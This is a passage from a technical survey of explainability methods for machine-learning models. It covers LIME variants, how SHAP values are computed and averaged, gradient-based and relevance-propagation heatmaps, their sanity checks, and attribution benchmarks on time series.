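*AttributionLab* (2023) avoids that weakness by using artificial networks whose correct explanations are known. LIME failed one of its two tests when Quickshift drew the patches and the other when the Felzenszwalb algorithm did. It passed both with Segment Anything, a large pre-trained segmentation model.

Scanned documents are images, but their important parts are blocks of text, which an algorithm designed for photographs tends to break up. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, compared ways of dividing scanned invoices, budgets and forms into pieces. They measured how closely repeated runs of LIME agreed on the ranking of the pieces, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also started from a blank page, restored the pieces in LIME's order of importance and scored how quickly the classifier's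 confidence rose (higher is better).

| Pieces | Agreement between runs | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The plain grid gave the most stable explanations even though it ignores the layout of the page. Stability seems to come largely from having few pieces, since adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the explanations much less stable. Boxes around text did best on the restoration test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

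The choice of pieces also affected whether LIME exposed a known fault. Many documents in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals their class, and classifiers learn to rely on it. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. An auditor using SLIC could easily have concluded that the classifier was not relying on the code.

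A person can also draw the regions by hand, as *LIMEcraft* (2021) proposes. This helps when an object is noisy or partly covered, but somebody has to do it for every picture, and a region that nobody draws cannot appear in the explanation.

### Versions for language models

Recent methods for text use a language model to try to avoid broken sentences. In Mihaila and colleagues' method, the words kept in each copy of the text stay unchanged, and a language model fills the gaps. Half of the fillings are meant to preserve the prediction and half to change it. The method needs only 20 copies per text, compared with thousands for LIME.

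The new method was tested on classifiers built on BERT, an older language model, with 150 short texts. Each method was scored on how well it ranked the words that people had marked as reasons for the label above the other words. Random guessing would score 0.5. The original LIME scored 0.51 on film reviews, 0.34 on toxic posts and 0.26 on ungrammatical sentences. The new method scored 0.68, 0.63 and 0.60.

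These are clear gains, but agreement with people again measures plausibility. Rewriting also changes what a coefficient means. If the language model replaces "terrible" with "great", the coefficient measures the contrast between those two words instead of the effect of removing "terrible". The explanation therefore depends partly on which words the language model produces as positive.

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) needs no altered text once it is trained. It uses a small network to predict each word's importance from the language model's internal representation of the text. On four classification tasks, its results agreed with those of LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time, and it ran about 100 times faster. But it needs access to the model's internals, so unlike LIME it is not model-agnostic. Because it is trained to match importance scores like LIME's, it can also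 reproduce their errors.

LIME needs a number to predict, so using it on a language model that writes free text also requires choosing a score, such as the probability that the model would still write the same answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues that switching off parts of words corrupts the grammar too badly for this task, and builds a version of LIME that switches off whole sentences. This keeps the altered prompts readable, but the explanation can no longer single out one word, such as a "not" that reversed the meaning of a sentence.

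## How SHAP is computed for each kind of model

SHAP, like LIME, explains one prediction by comparing the model's outputs when different parts of the input are switched off. Both methods turn those outputs into one number per feature, but LIME's numbers depend on a kernel width that nobody has a good rule for setting, while SHAP takes its weights from a theorem in game theory. SHAP's calculation grows so fast with the number of features that researchers have written separate algorithms for different families of models.

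### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the winnings rise when they join. A member who joins late may receive little because somebody else already does the same job, so the rule averages each member's gain over every possible order of joining:

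φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of members, v(S) is what a group S wins on its own, and the sum runs over all groups S without member i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls balance, symmetry, additivity and zero element:

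- **Balance:** the shares add up to the whole team's winnings.
- **Symmetry:** two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Additivity:** if the team plays two games, a member's share of the combined winnings is the sum of their shares in each.
- **Zero element:** a member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to single predictions under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The features are the team, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the input's values and the others vary. The winnings are the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. The paper also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions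 add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution does not fall when the model changes to rely on it more, which the paper calls consistency.

Some older methods for trees lack consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that predict a patient's risk. The first gives 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second also adds 10 for anyone with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, one such method, which follows the patient's path down the tree, lowers cough's contribution from 40 to 25, although cough now matters more. SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

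### SHAP on the switch model

For the input A=1, B=1, G=0, the switch model's output is 10 and its average output is 5, so SHAP has 5 points to divide. It needs the average output for each set of fixed features:

| Features fixed at A=1, B=1, G=0 | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| A | 7.5 |
| B | 7.5 |
| G | 5 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and G | 10 |
| B and G | 5 |
| All three | 10 |

With only A fixed, for example, the output is 10 whenever G is 0 and averages 5 when G is 1, which gives 7.5. The contributions in each order follow by subtraction:

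| Order | A adds | B adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A, G, B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B, A, G | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B, G, A | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| G, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| G, B, A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **3.75** | **1.25** | **0** |

The values add up to 5, as they should, but two of them are easy to misunderstand. With G at 0, the output is 10 whether B is 0 or 1, so B had no effect on this prediction. B still gets 1.25 because it joins before G in some orders. At that point G could still be 1, so learning that B is 1 raises the average prediction.

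G gets a value of zero even though it determined which of the other two inputs counted. Fixing G at 0 raises the average by 2.5 when only A is already fixed and lowers it by 2.5 when only B is, so the two effects cancel. The zero-element condition guarantees that a feature that never matters gets zero, but features that matter a great deal can also get zero.

### Sampling, trees and deep networks

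The switch model needed eight averages because three features have 2³ subsets. In general, n features have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and about 18 quintillion for 64. Each average can also require many runs of the model.

**KernelSHAP** is model-agnostic. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and gives each subset S this weight:

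π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the average prediction and the actual one. With three features, the other six subsets each have a weight of 1/3. The best linear fit to the eight averages in the table is 5 plus 3.75 for A, 1.25 for B and 0 for G, the same values as before.

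With 20 features, KernelSHAP gives a subset of one feature, or of 19, about 49,000 times the weight of a subset of ten. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, but KernelSHAP gives copies with almost every feature switched off as much weight as those close to the original. Its explanations are local because they concern one prediction, although the copies used to compute them may look nothing like the input.

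When there are more than a few features, KernelSHAP samples subsets of them instead of trying every subset. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model evaluations than an earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy. KernelSHAP's values still change from one run to the next, as LIME's do.

**TreeSHAP** avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. To find the average prediction for one subset of fixed features, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree. At each question about a fixed feature, it follows the branch that the input takes. At a question about any other feature, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way.

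Repeating this for every subset would take far too long. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once, tracking the share of subsets of each size that would reach each branch. It has to track each size separately because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. Because Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can then sum the values from all the trees in a model.

For a model with n features and T trees, each with at most L leaves and depth D, Tree SHAP's running time grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ⁿ. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a prediction in 0.08 seconds for a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

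**Deep SHAP** approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It divides the network into simple components whose Shapley values can be computed quickly, such as a linear layer or a step that takes the maximum of several numbers. It then passes the contributions backwards from the output to the input with a version of the chain rule from calculus. This is much faster than KernelSHAP, but combining the components this way treats the network as if it were linear, so the result can be wrong even when the values for every component are exact.

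If a linear model's features are independent, each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. This requires no special algorithm, and *Methods Overview* points out that statisticians could already compute it from the regression.

### How to average over absent features

The inputs of the switch model are independent, so there was only one sensible way to average over the absent ones. When features are correlated, there are two:

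- **Marginal averaging** draws the absent features from the data without regard to the fixed ones: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z_rest) ].
- **Conditional averaging** draws them only from cases that share the fixed values: v(S) = E[ f(Z) | Z_S = x_S ].

Here x_S is the input's values on the fixed features, and Z is a random case from the data. Researchers also call the two approaches interventional and observational. A simpler variant, baseline SHAP, gives each absent feature a single reference value.

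Suppose that A and B in the switch model's data are always equal, while the model itself stays the same. For the input A=1, B=1, G=0, the values are:

| | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Under conditional averaging, fixing either A or B also fixes the other, so whichever comes first gets all 5 points. Marginal averaging still gives A more credit, but it does so by running the model on A=1, B=0, a combination that never occurs.

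The case for marginal averaging is that an explanation should describe the model. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second, with data in which the two are always equal. When both are 1, conditional averaging gives each input 0.25, including the one the model ignores. Marginal averaging gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. Janzing and colleagues argue that the inputs to the model cause its output, however they are related in the world, so an analyst should measure the effect of one input by setting it directly and leaving the others alone, as marginal averaging does.

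Supporters of conditional averaging object to the impossible inputs that marginal averaging can create. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) also argues against testing a model on combinations that its data never contain. Nothing in training constrained the model's score for such a combination, so the score may be close to arbitrary, and marginal averaging can let it affect the explanation of an ordinary input.

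Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. However, this test favours marginal averaging by design, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the score (here the log odds of default) falls when a feature is set to its average.

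Their other experiment, on learning from data, used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When they ranked genes by the average size of their SHAP values, conditional averaging found more of the 40 than marginal averaging did. With marginal averaging, an Elastic Net model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, did better than the Lasso. Choosing a different model can therefore provide part of the advantage of conditional averaging.

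Conditional values can also expose a proxy. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted mortality, but conditional values still attributed part of the prediction to it because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. An auditor could use these values to check whether a model relies indirectly on a characteristic that the lender excluded. Refusal letters must name factors the lender scored, so marginal averaging suits them better.

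*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that conditional averaging requires a further model of how the features are related, and errors in that model can end up in the explanation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds marginal values much simpler to estimate. This helps explain why KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP usually compute marginal values, even though Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional ones and treated feature independence as an approximation.

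### When exact SHAP values are feasible

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, with independent features, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction of the proof is easy. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

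The proof of the other direction computes the average n + 1 times, each time making every feature more likely to take the input's value. The proportions in which subsets of different sizes contribute change each time, so the results form a system of equations that can be solved for the contribution of each size. The SHAP values are then calculated from the solution.

The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. For logistic regression, computing it is #P-hard, even if every input is an independent coin toss. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and computer scientists do not expect a fast general method to exist. Computing the average is at least as hard for neural networks built from sigmoid units, which are small logistic regressions. For logistic regression, an analyst can avoid the problem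 by explaining the log odds, which are linear, instead of the probability.

Conditional averaging over correlated features is much harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that it can be intractable even for a model that just outputs one of its features. This happens when the analyst takes the correlations directly from a dataset, and also under naive Bayes, one of the simplest ways to describe correlated features, which assumes the features are independent once a single common cause is known.

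This result affected TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues had presented as an exact method for conditional values. In Janzing's example, the model ignores its second input, so its tree never splits on that input, and TreeSHAP's average incorrectly stays at 0.5 when the second input is fixed at 1. The correct conditional average is 1, because the first input must then be 1 as well. Janzing and colleagues report that the SHAP software later switched its tree method to marginal averaging.

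Later work extended the tractable cases. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time method for decision trees when each feature depends only on the one before it. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the ways of averaging. The table combines these results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues. "Fast" means computation time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means a proof rules out a fast general method under standard assumptions.

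| Model | Independent features | Correlations from a dataset, marginal | Correlations from a dataset, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that add up scores | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that output the class with the most votes | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

SHAP values can be fast to compute for a forest's average score but hard to compute for the same forest's final vote. For neural networks, even baseline SHAP is hard to compute.

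SHAP is easier to compute for some restricted networks. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarised networks, whose weights and activations can take only two values. Computing SHAP for these networks remains hard if the number of layers is fixed, but takes polynomial time if the width is fixed.

Another option is to compute asymmetric Shapley values instead, which give up the symmetry condition and count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proved that, under naive Bayes, these values are tractable for decision trees, for which ordinary conditional values are hard.

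These proofs concern the worst case, so computing exact values for a particular network may still be manageable. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes them for ordinary neural networks without testing every subset of features. The method takes a block of subsets, such as all those that include one feature and exclude another, and proves upper and lower limits on the network's output across the block. If the limits are far apart, it splits the block and repeats the process on the smaller blocks.

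The standard exact program ran out of memory above about a million subsets. The new method computed exact values for tabular data with up to 2²⁵ subsets, or about 33 million. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to find each SHAP value to within 10% of the network's output. It also computed exact values for an image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 patches, in 34 seconds, because large blocks of subsets gave the same output. But it failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features alone does not predict whether it will work.

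Exact values also let people check the estimates they normally use. On three of the larger datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that KernelSHAP could not match their method's accuracy even with all the available GPU memory. LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The accuracy of TreeMSR, another recent estimator, varied widely between datasets.

### Long texts, images and mixed inputs

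Bodria and colleagues list SHAP as usable on any type of data. As with LIME, someone must first choose how to divide the input into pieces. For images and long texts, the pieces must be large enough to keep the number of subsets manageable.

Grouping features can change how SHAP divides credit. Suppose a text classifier's score rises by 12 points only if three particular words are all present. SHAP gives each word 4 points. If the analyst merges two of the words into a phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get 6 points, even though neither the text nor the model has changed.

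The same issue arises when researchers add up the values afterwards. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores how much each token (a word or part of a word) in a source text contributed to each token of a language model's answer. It then sums these scores to rate whole sentences. Additivity justifies summing over the answer's tokens, but summing over the tokens of a source sentence is a choice, because treating that sentence as a single feature can give a different score.

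*TokenSHAP* (2024) applies SHAP to models that write text. It removes parts of the prompt and measures how similar the new response is to the original, based on the words they share and how rare those words are. This works without access to the model's internals. But it could give a low score to a part of the prompt that reversed the answer, because responses such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share almost all their words.

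For models that combine pictures and text, *MM-SHAP* (2022) computes Shapley values for text tokens and image patches together. It replaces omitted tokens with a mask and sets the pixels of omitted patches to zero. It then adds up the absolute Shapley values for each data type and calculates each type's share of the total, such as 70% for text and 30% for the image. To keep the comparison fair, it uses about as many patches as text tokens, which meant 16 patches for most of its examples. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extends the measure to models that generate text.

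A percentage for each data type cannot show whether a word mattered only because of something in the picture. To find this out, researchers measure interactions, which are the effects of a pair of features beyond the effects of each alone. In the switch model, the interaction between A and G for the input A=1, B=1, G=0 is +2.5, and the one between B and G is −2.5. G therefore strengthens A and weakens B, which its SHAP value of zero does not show. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes such interactions between every image patch and every text token.

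The number of interactions grows quickly with the length of the text, since 1,000 words form almost 500,000 pairs and many more groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) can search texts of this length by assuming that only a few combinations matter, so it can fail when many do. It removes words in chosen patterns and finds the important combinations with techniques engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.

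*ProxySPEX* (2025) further reduces the number of calls to the language model by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs and searching the trees for combinations. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), it is about as faithful as SPEX with a tenth as many calls. The same paper warns that people find the resulting combinations hard to interpret. It also notes that SPEX's results were compared with lists of words annotators had marked as relevant. This comparison can show whether SPEX found the right words, but not whether it combined them correctly.

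## How image heatmaps fare on time series and graphs

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a model by running it many times on altered inputs. Most heatmap methods for neural networks use the network's internal calculations instead, and some need only one forward and one backward pass. This makes them fast, but they work only on neural networks, and some require a particular kind of layer. Researchers developed most of them for photographs.

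### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency is the simplest of these methods. An image classifier computes a score S for each class, and the method colours each input number xᵢ by how fast the score changes when that number changes slightly:

Eᵢ(x) = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Networks learn through backpropagation, which computes such derivatives for their weights. It can also compute the derivative for every pixel in one backward pass.

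If the switch model's formula is extended to inputs between 0 and 1, its gradient at A=1, B=0, G=0 is 10 for A, 0 for B and −10 for G. These values match the correct local explanation.

On a large network, raw gradients look noisy. They can also be close to zero for a decisive pixel if the network's confidence is so high that a small change to the pixel hardly moves the score. Several variants try to fix these problems. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at the network's ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero.

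Grad-CAM produces smoother maps by working on a layer deep inside the network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in the last convolutional layer's feature maps.
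2. Average the gradients over each map k to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the map's value at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and keep the positive part: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

Suppose one map responds to ears, with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and another responds to grass, with a 3 in the bottom right. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. Grad-CAM keeps the 2 and discards the −3, so the viewer sees the ear but not the grass that counted against "dog".

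Steps 1 to 3 can run on any layer whose numbers form groups. Step 4 needs a spatial grid, because each position in the feature map must correspond to a patch of the picture. A fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input, has no such positions to enlarge. The averaging in step 2 also makes most sense if a filter detects the same pattern everywhere, as it does in a convolutional layer.

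Vision transformers are a less clear case. They cut an image into square patches and use attention to pass information between all the patches. The patches still form a grid, so Grad-CAM can run. But after several layers, the numbers stored for the patch over the dog's ear may describe the whole dog or the background.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps on 50,000 photographs. They removed pixels in order of importance, restored them in the same order, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. A good heatmap makes the probability fall quickly during removal and rise quickly during restoration, so the score was the average probability during restoration minus the average during removal. On a transformer with 16-pixel patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.21, while seven other existing methods scored between 0.37 and 0.50. It also came last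 on a transformer with 32-pixel patches. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM tied for best of five related methods, but that comparison did not include the methods that beat it on transformers.

Several newer methods use attention directly. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights across layers, and LeGrad takes the gradient with respect to the attention scores. Neither works on a network without attention, and Schinagl and colleagues warn that such methods can understate the information that passes through a transformer's other parts.

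### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of input i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1.

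The rule produces very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.9, the denominator is 0.1, so the same relevance of 3 becomes 120 and −117. Practitioners therefore use modified rules, and the best rule depends on the layer. For VGG-16, a standard image network, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used one rule for the first layer, another for the convolutional layers, a third for the pooling layers that shrink the feature maps, and the basic rule for the fully connected layers. The convolutional rule also had a setting that changed with depth.

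Attention needs another rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas the basic rule assumes fixed weights. Schinagl and colleagues list a version of LRP for transformers that adds such a rule. LRP can therefore cover new architectures, but someone has to develop a rule for each new kind of layer and test whether it is faithful.

### The randomisation tests and the dispute over them

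In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular heatmaps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and redrew the heatmap. For Inception v3, an image network, they did this in 17 stages, starting at the output. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

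When the model's weights were randomised, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, a bird's outline stayed visible after several stages of randomisation because both methods multiply by the input. However, so many values had switched between positive and negative that the correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

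These results made many researchers wary of guided backpropagation, but later work questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the two heatmaps can match even if the method describes both networks correctly. They designed tasks in which the right answer differed from what a random network would highlight. One task placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients.

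Binder and colleagues found a different problem, which is that a useless method can get an excellent score. A method scores better when its heatmaps before and after randomisation are less similar, and two maps of pure noise are barely similar at all. They also showed why some similarity is legitimate. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake in an image, no change to the later layers can make the network respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch blank both times. In ResNet-34, whose connections let signals skip layers, randomising a layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals.

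When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with a blurred copy instead, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This result is not conclusive either, because covering parts of an image creates unnatural pictures. The randomisation test is useful for catching methods whose maps stay the same when the model's behaviour changes completely, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change. Researchers still use it, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the heatmaps of a modified transformer changed substantially.

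### Moving an explainer from one network to another

Another way to cover more architectures is to train a separate network to draw the heatmaps. Schinagl and colleagues trained such a network to do well on removal and restoration for one fixed classifier. Training took about four and a half hours on four GPUs, and each image then took 0.016 seconds to explain.

Each new classifier would normally need its own explainer. To test whether an explainer could work for a different classifier, the team swapped the explainers of their two transformers, one of which cuts images into 16-pixel patches and the other into 32-pixel patches. They also tried briefly refining the explainer with three training steps on the image being explained, using the new classifier's responses. The table gives two scores, one based only on how the pixels rank in importance and one that also considers the size of their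 importance values. Higher is better for both.

| Classifier explained | Score | Own explainer | Explainer moved from the other classifier | Moved and refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches | Order | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| 16-pixel patches | Order and size | 0.471 | 0.417 | 0.427 |
| 32-pixel patches | Order | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 |
| 32-pixel patches | Order and size | 0.589 | 0.544 | 0.590 |

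Moving the explainer between classifiers lowered its score by 5.5% to 11.5%. A competing method that optimises each heatmap separately lost 13.6% to 32.4% when its heatmaps were moved between the same classifiers. Refinement recovered the whole loss in three of the four cases.

The recovery looks better than it is because the table compares a refined explainer with an unrefined one. In a nearly identical test on the 16-pixel classifier, refining the classifier's own explainer raised its order score from 0.716 to 0.756, which left the moved explainer slightly behind. Refinement also optimises the order score directly, and for this classifier it recovered little of the score that includes size.

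The two classifiers are also closely related, and the test used only photographs that were easy enough to classify correctly. Both networks probably rely on the same object in such images. In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues made the networks rely on different features. They retrained the 16-pixel classifier with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and it learned to use the circle. The old explainer highlighted ordinary features of the picture and shifted towards the circle only as it was refined. An explainer moved to a new classifier without refinement can therefore produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe that classifier.

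### What a heatmap leaves out of a time series

Gradient saliency runs on a time series without modification, because the readings are numbers. Grad-CAM runs if the network has convolutional layers along the time axis. A filter in such a layer often combines readings from all the sensors, and Grad-CAM then gives one value per moment, with no separate values for each sensor.

Heatmaps face a harder problem when the important property of a series is not located at any one moment. Suppose a network recognises a worn bearing because it vibrates 120 times a second instead of 100. No single reading contains this information. A heatmap may colour the peaks, leading an engineer to look for something unusual about them. *What about the Latent Space?* tested such cases with artificial series and real machine-maintenance data. Common saliency methods did not give interpretable results when the informative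 pattern was in a latent space, meaning in properties of the series other than its values at particular times.

An engineer can convert the series into a spectrum, which shows how much of each frequency the series contains, and compute the heatmap over frequencies. The conversion is reversible, so it leaves the network's prediction unchanged, but the engineer has to suspect that frequency matters before choosing this method.

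A heatmap can't easily show that a network depends on the order of events or the delay between them. For example, a network might raise an alarm only when pressure spikes exactly five seconds after temperature does. A heatmap would mark both spikes, but it would look the same for a network that needs both spikes and ignores their timing. On a machine with a different delay, only the second network would raise the alarm.

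Some heatmap methods give no credit to an input whose value is zero, even when the output depends on that zero. In the switch model, G=0 makes A count. For A=1, B=0, G=0, gradient × input gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 0. It also gives G a value of 0, because it multiplies G's gradient of −10 by zero. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives G nothing either. This usually affects only black pixels in a photograph, but in a time series zero can be a temperature, a stopped motor or a flat line on a heart monitor, and the network's output may depend on it.

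Di Martino and Delmastro (2022), in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, found that most methods for time series were adapted from vision and language. They warned that these methods may miss recurring patterns and correlations between sensors.

### Benchmarks on time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of these methods on series with several measurements at each time step. They generated 70 artificial datasets from ten layouts and seven kinds of random process. Each example had 50 measurements at each of 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. They added a constant to a chosen block of cells for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew which cells distinguished the classes. They trained recurrent networks, which read a series step by step, temporal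 convolutional networks (TCNs) and transformers. They applied ten attribution methods to the models that classified more than 95% of examples correctly.

The methods usually identified the right time steps but not the right measurements. If one measurement mattered at step 20, they marked nearly all 50 measurements at that step as important. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and for the LSTM, a common recurrent network, the methods' rankings were hard to distinguish from random ones.

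Ismail and colleagues proposed a fix that can be added to any of these methods. It blanks out one time step at a time and records how much the whole heatmap changes. For the steps that cause a large change, it then does the same for each measurement and multiplies the two results. The table shows scores for a TCN on two of the layouts, combining precision (the share of highlighted cells that carry information) and recall (the share of informative cells that the method highlights).

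| Informative block | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Deep SHAP | Gradient with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the middle | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.344 | 0.399 |
| In a different place each time | 0.225 | 0.241 | 0.288 | 0.335 |

The repair helps, but the scores are still low, and it takes far more computation. It also masks cells by setting them to zero, which is reasonable for artificial data centred near zero but not for a series in which zero has its own meaning.

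The benchmark's design may explain part of the low scores. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object to its assumption that a network uses all of the planted information and nothing else. A rough calculation supports their objection. In the larger layouts, at least 875 cells, more than 35% of the total, are informative. With independent noise of standard deviation 1 and a shift of 1 up or down, the average of just 50 of these cells lies about seven standard errors from the midpoint between the two shifts. A network could classify almost perfectly from those 50 cells, and a perfectly faithful heatmap would then have a recall below 6%.

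Turbé and colleagues also object that the class depends on a constant shift, so a network can succeed without learning anything about time. Their own artificial dataset requires a network to learn how values depend on each other over time and to use at least two measurements. They added FordA, a public time series dataset, and a dataset of electrocardiograms, then tested six attribution methods on three kinds of network. For one transformer applied to an electrocardiogram, four of the methods produced very different maps.

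Turbé and colleagues scored each method by corrupting the readings it ranked highest, then those it ranked lowest, and measuring how far the network's output fell. Because unfamiliar data can make a network fail, an earlier evaluation method, ROAR, retrains the network on corrupted data, but the retrained network may rely on different features from the original. Turbé and colleagues instead corrupted a random share of the data throughout the original training, so that the network was used to corrupted data. This makes the test fairer for networks trained this way, but it can't be applied directly to a network that a hospital has already trained on clean data.

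A later comparison by Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), *Don't Get Me Wrong*, rated nine methods on six measures and found that none was consistently ahead. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) argues for examining how scores vary between series as well as their average, since a method with a good average can still fail badly on some patients' data.

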